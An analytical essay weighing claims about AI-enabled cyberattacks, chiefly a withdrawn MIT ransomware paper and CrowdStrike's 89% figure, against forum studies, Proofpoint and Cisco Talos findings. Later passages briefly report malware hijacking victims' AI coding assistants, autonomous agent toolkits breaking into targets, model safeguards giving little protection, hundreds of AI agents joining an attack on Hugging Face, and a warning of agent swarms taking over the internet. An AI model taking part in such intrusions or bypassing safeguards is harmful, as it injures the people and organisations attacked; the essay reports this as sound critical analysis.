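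Some of the paper's other material is sounder. It cites demonstrations such as IBM's DeepLocker, in which researchers built malware that actually used AI, and acknowledges in its conclusion that some of the functions it describes came from "controlled environments". It also cites a 2024 Microsoft report on attackers experimenting with language models, but the groups in that report were mainly government-backed hackers rather than ransomware gangs.

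The paper, which carried MIT's name, also repeated an inflated statistic from the security industry. It states that AI-generated phishing emails have increased by over 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from the vendor SlashNext. The release's headline announced a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since ChatGPT's launch, but did not limit this to emails written by AI. As with Darktrace's 135%, an increase that followed ChatGPT's release was presented as one that AI had caused.

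### Safe Security's interest and "cyberslop"

Safe Security stood to gain from the claim. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper* (2025), an article on the blog Pivot to AI, reported that the company sells an agentic AI product, advertises it as developed with MIT and used the paper as evidence of the problem it says the product solves. The withdrawn paper recommends AI-driven "risk quantification", or estimating the likelihood and cost of an attack, and cites Safe Security's blog in support.

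The title page listed two Safe Security employees as authors, so readers could see that a vendor was involved. Beaumont complained that Siegel and several other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board and that the paper did not disclose this. If the lead author also advised the company, readers had less reason to expect the two university researchers to act as a check on the two company employees.

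Hutchins saw the paper as part of a growing trend of technology companies "disguising marketing blog posts as academic research", sometimes in respected journals. This one was a working paper, a draft that researchers circulate before formal review, and the MIT group published it on its own website, not in a journal. Many people who saw "MIT" in a headline would not have known the difference between a working paper and a journal article.

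Beaumont calls this "cyberslop", his word for baseless claims about generative AI threats that people publish for profit. He argues that vendors have a reason to produce it because they earn less from basic security than from new products. This is plausible, since most large organisations already own tools for installing updates and managing passwords, so vendors need a new problem to make a new sale. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because many vendors make good money from those basic tools and could profit from scaring people about weak passwords.

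A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Safe Security would have had the same interest in publishing the 80% figure if it had been correct, and disclosing the advisory roles would not have corrected the count. The case against the figure depends on the paper's arithmetic and citations, which anyone can check without knowing who advised whom, though the undisclosed tie was a reason to check them sooner.

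Beaumont also wrote that attackers still get in through "the classics", such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. Any serious incident response company would say the same three years into the generative AI craze, he argued in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. Akira, one of the paper's eight groups, exploited a known flaw in SonicWall equipment in a June 2025 attack, according to a November 2025 update to an advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. The gang had claimed about $244 million in proceeds by late September.

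One flaw in one attack can't rule out AI elsewhere in Akira's operations, and Beaumont went too far when he concluded that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". He could not see every attacker's tools, and FunkSec was at least a possible example. However, Siegel and colleagues agreed with him on the basics. They wrote that a significant portion of attacks exploit unpatched software, badly configured systems and stolen passwords, and they proposed using AI to automate the repairs.

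## CrowdStrike's 89 percent figure and the evidence on how attackers use AI

CrowdStrike's software watches for intrusions on customers' computers, so the company has much better data than Siegel and colleagues had. But its best-known AI statistic seems to rely on the same shortcut of counting by group.

On 24 February, CrowdStrike (2026) announced its yearly threat report in a press release with the subheading "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%". A CrowdStrike (2026) blog post from the same day described an 89% increase in attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. The blog post's wording covers all attacks by groups that CrowdStrike has linked to AI, whether or not they used it in a given attack, while the subheading refers only to attacks that used AI.

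The blog post is right, because its wording matches CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). The press release also misstated a second figure. According to the report, the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before they are publicly disclosed, rose 42% to "dozens". The press release said that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before disclosure, which would be thousands. This mistake has nothing to do with AI and suggests careless drafting, though both errors made the threat look bigger.

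### What CrowdStrike counted

In the report's chapter on AI, CrowdStrike doesn't explain what makes a group "AI-enabled", how many groups qualify or whether it counted the same ones in both years. One chart compares "threats from AI" in 2024 and 2025 for four named groups, with increases of 109%, 134%, 16% and 88%. One of the four is Punk Spider, a ransomware group. Elsewhere, CrowdStrike writes that Punk Spider carried out 198 intrusions of all kinds in 2025, an increase of exactly 134%, so the company apparently treated every Punk Spider intrusion as an AI threat.

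A figure produced this way can rise without any increase in the use of AI. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and uses a chatbot in 10 of them each year. Attacks by this AI-enabled adversary have risen by 89%, but the share that involved AI has fallen from 10% to about 5%.

The figure can also rise because analysts label more groups as AI users. Suppose group A carries out 100 attacks every year and group B carries out 89. If CrowdStrike starts counting B only in 2025, after finding an AI-written script among its files, the total rises 89%, from 100 to 189, although neither group has become more active.

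CrowdStrike may have avoided the second problem. It wrote that most groups that adopted AI had increased their attacks since 2024, which suggests that it compared each group with its own past. But a list of AI adopters drawn up at the end of 2025 would still over-represent groups whose attacks had increased, because each extra intrusion gives analysts another chance to find traces of AI.

The AI chapter doesn't include the obvious comparison, which is how fast attacks by other groups grew. The nearest substitute is the 27% rise in all intrusions that CrowdStrike reported in summer 2025, for a slightly different period. Attacks by the AI-enabled groups grew about three times as fast, which could mean that AI helps groups attack more often or that CrowdStrike is more likely to label busy groups as AI-enabled.

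### Whether AI explains the faster break-ins

In its press release, CrowdStrike wrote that average breakout time had fallen to 29 minutes "as AI accelerated attacks". In its blog post, it gave the same number without naming AI as the cause. The time had fallen 40%, from 48 minutes. CrowdStrike called this a 65% increase in speed, which is also correct, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65.

CrowdStrike's average breakout time had been falling for years, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. ChatGPT came out too late in 2022 to explain the first drop. The 2025 drop was the steepest in percentage terms, and AI may have contributed to it.

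The most detailed example of a fast attack in CrowdStrike's report doesn't mention AI. A group called Chatty Spider persuaded a law firm employee to grant remote access through a standard Microsoft support tool, and within about four minutes the group was trying to copy files out with ordinary software. The report's pages on breakout time don't compare intrusions with and without AI-written scripts, which could show whether AI made attackers faster.

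### The cases behind the number

The named cases are much better evidence than the percentage. In mid-2025, Fancy Bear, a group linked to the Russian state, attacked Ukrainian government bodies with malware called LAMEHUG. The malware sent prewritten requests over the internet to a language model, which wrote the commands for gathering system information and documents. Most malware carries its commands inside it, so this method might help LAMEHUG get past scanners that look for known commands. But CrowdStrike judged LAMEHUG no more effective than ordinary malware and considered it an experiment.

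Punk Spider, the group behind Akira, used scripts written by Google's Gemini to steal passwords from backup systems, and probably used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for scripts that destroyed evidence. Unlike the withdrawn MIT paper, CrowdStrike described specific tools and what they did, but its evidence doesn't show that Punk Spider used AI in all 198 intrusions.

AI may have had the largest effect on Famous Chollima, a North Korean operation whose members get jobs at foreign companies under false names. They used AI to invent identities, manage several accounts and do the programming work they were hired for. CrowdStrike reported that the group's activity doubled in 2025. AI is a plausible reason, since it could let one person hold more jobs, but CrowdStrike did not test this.

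The press release left out some details of another case, saying that "adversaries" had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The report describes a single incident in August 2025, in which one unidentified attacker slipped malicious code into Nx, a set of tools for programmers. The code used AI assistants already installed on victims' computers to help steal passwords and cryptocurrency. More than 90 CrowdStrike customers were running it.

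CrowdStrike's analysts were also more restrained than its marketing. They wrote that AI mainly improved established techniques and that attackers had not adopted autonomous agents at scale.

### The August report

On 3 August, CrowdStrike (2026) released a second report, on threat hunting, and announced that AI was "now embedded across modern adversary operations". Citing the report, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop said AI-enabled malicious activity had surged 89% "during the past year". But the new report covered the 12 months to June 2026, so CrowdStrike had probably reused its February figure, which covered 2025. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) later described the 89% as a surge in "AI-enabled cyber threats" and did not mention groups.

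The August announcement also included a new AI statistic: alerts triggered by AI agents had grown 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people. This is not a count of AI attacks. In its blog post on the report, CrowdStrike (2026) said that customers' own use of AI was producing more signals for threat hunters to check, which made it harder to tell malicious activity from normal AI behaviour.

CrowdStrike also found that when someone published working code for exploiting a flaw, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours. It acknowledged that attackers had been getting faster since before the most advanced AI models appeared, and predicted that those models would speed them up further.

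SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that total intrusions rose by only about 4%, even though CrowdStrike had started counting automated attacks. The company attributed this to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. Even if that is right, a 4% rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already let criminals attack on a vastly larger scale.

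No practitioner seems to have publicly criticized the 89 percent figure in detail, as Beaumont and Hutchins did with the MIT paper. The MIT paper included a table of groups and attacks that critics could check, but CrowdStrike published none for its figure, so the lack of criticism doesn't show that the figure is sound.

### Evidence that AI has changed little so far

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, an academic paper by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), looks for discussion of AI in the forums where cybercriminals trade tools and advice. The researchers searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years for terms such as "GPT" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. After removing discussions that began before ChatGPT's release, they had 97,895 threads up to December 2025.

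Software grouped the threads by topic, and the researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand. They chose 600 at random and used a language model to select the rest for relevance to vibe coding. Without the random samples, coding with AI would have looked far more common than it was. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The forums were full of talk about AI, but hacking had changed little. Criminals had advertised "dark AI" chatbots with no safety limits, and most of the interest came from people asking for free access. Beginners got little out of coding assistants, since they could already download working scripts and didn't know enough to correct the AI's mistakes. Skilled users saved some time on routine programming. AI made the most difference to schemes that depend on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

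The researchers later added data up to July 2026 and found one clear change. Starting in January, forum users took up Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did. They used it mostly for ordinary software, and beginners still struggled. Many users announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Anyone can join these forums, so the researchers saw little of state hackers or closed criminal groups. Someone with a working method also has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues answer that a real breakthrough would have led to a trade in tools and tutorials, as earlier ones did, and that they found no such trade for hacking. Their argument is convincing for mass-market crime, but less so for a gang that would earn more by keeping its tools to itself.

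At a conference in Dublin in November 2026, Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security vendor Proofpoint, called the claim that AI automatically makes attackers better at hacking "marketing nonsense" (Coker, 2026, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*). One of her examples was TA4903, a group that impersonates US government agencies and used to write sophisticated emails. Since it adopted AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. Its AI-built phishing sites look alike, which makes them easier to spot.

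Larson also described malware whose behavior was completely different from the description in its code comments. In August 2026, attackers used language models to write an exploit called BlueMoon from software update notes. It often misfired and was so noisy that defenders could easily identify it. Contrary to Adi Shamir's 2023 prediction, Larson thought that flawless spelling could make a scam less believable, because real people make mistakes.

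Larson works for a vendor, but her message does little to sell new AI products. It does suit an established vendor, since she also argued that defence stays the same whether or not attackers use AI. Her examples may also be skewed towards failures, because researchers can easily recognise a clumsy AI-written email but may mistake a good one for a person's work. She did accept that AI has made attackers faster and let them run larger campaigns.

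### Evidence of real change

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the attackers' own files. Coding assistants log what their users type, and careless attackers leave their logs behind. In 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the vendor Cisco, collected many of these logs, along with the programs the AI had helped write.

One operator, apparently a French speaker, used AI to turn public research on a flaw in web software into a system for breaking into servers and collecting passwords. The operator's target list had 9,180 entries, and Talos found stolen data from 54 targets. A Spanish speaker built an AI agent that copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. The most advanced example was Hephaestus, a toolkit of more than a dozen specialised agents that could run an operation without human help, from the first search for weaknesses to lasting access.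 Its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia.

Talos was careful about what it attributed to AI. One operator hijacked file-sharing programs to mine cryptocurrency and used AI throughout the servers behind the operation, but Talos reported that the recovered conversations did not directly connect AI to the mining tools. Counting every attack by a group that uses AI as an AI attack would have included all the machines this operator hijacked.

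Cisco's Talos group wrote that attackers' use of AI was "exploding", but it published case studies without a count of attacks using AI, so its evidence can't show how common they are. Like CrowdStrike, Cisco sells security products, and Talos advised companies to start exploring AI agents for defence.

Talos found that the safeguards AI companies build into their models gave little protection, while the Cambridge-led study by Hughes and colleagues concluded that these safeguards slowed criminals down. The findings may differ because the researchers observed different people. Many of the people in Talos's logs had managed to build something, while the forums in the Cambridge-led study also contain complaints from people who had not.

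The number of known software flaws has jumped. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number exploited roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Defenders and researchers also use AI to search for flaws, so the increase doesn't measure how criminals use AI.

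METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. The finding is evidence of what the agents are capable of, not of criminal use.

### How the findings fit together

Larson was talking about the quality of attacks, while CrowdStrike's 89% is about their number. Suppose a gang sends 1,000 phishing emails and fools 10 people. If it then uses AI to send 5,000 worse emails and fools 25, Larson would be right that the emails had got worse, but the gang would have more than twice as many victims.

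The sources also observed different attackers at different times. CrowdStrike's figure covers named groups in 2025, including state hackers. Most of the Cambridge-led study's data come from before 2026 and from the lower end of the criminal trade, where people mostly reuse others' tools. Talos looked at individuals who relied heavily on AI assistants, and some of those cases ran well into 2026. It can therefore be true both that an agent breaks into companies in Southeast Asia and that thousands of forum users can't get a script to work.

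All four found that results depend heavily on the attacker's skill. This weakens the sales claim that AI turns any amateur into an expert, but it also means that capable groups may gain the most.

### The case against cynicism

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* argues that practitioners who dismiss every disclosure as hype create "blind spots" for themselves. Forrester was defending reports by Anthropic and OpenAI on attackers' misuse of their models, which only those companies can see, though it conceded that the reports are also marketing. The argument applies well to CrowdStrike's account of LAMEHUG, from which defenders can learn how a new kind of malware works, but less well to the 89% figure, which gives them nothing specific to look for.

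In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the attack would work or how it would survive attempts to stop it. Johnson (2026) reported the exchange in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* and also quoted Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the vendor SentinelOne, who took the recent break-ins by AI agents seriously but thought talk of doom was distracting people from securing their systems.

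Alspach (2026) wrote in *Why The Cybersecurity Channel Is Essential As An AI Reality Check*, an analysis for the trade publication CRN, that fear-based marketing has gone into "overdrive" and that the dangers are real. Alspach suggested that buyers listen to the firms that install and run security products, since these firms see what happens inside many customers' networks. They do see this, but they also earn money from the products.

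Alspach's main example was Chris Schueler, who runs one such firm, Cyderes. Schueler uses AI heavily but called the idea of a SOC without people "ridiculous marketing jargon". He was more worried that no CISO had told him of extra budget for securing their organisation's own use of AI. His firm could profit from such budgets, but the risk is real. The attacker in the Nx incident used AI assistants that the victims had installed themselves.
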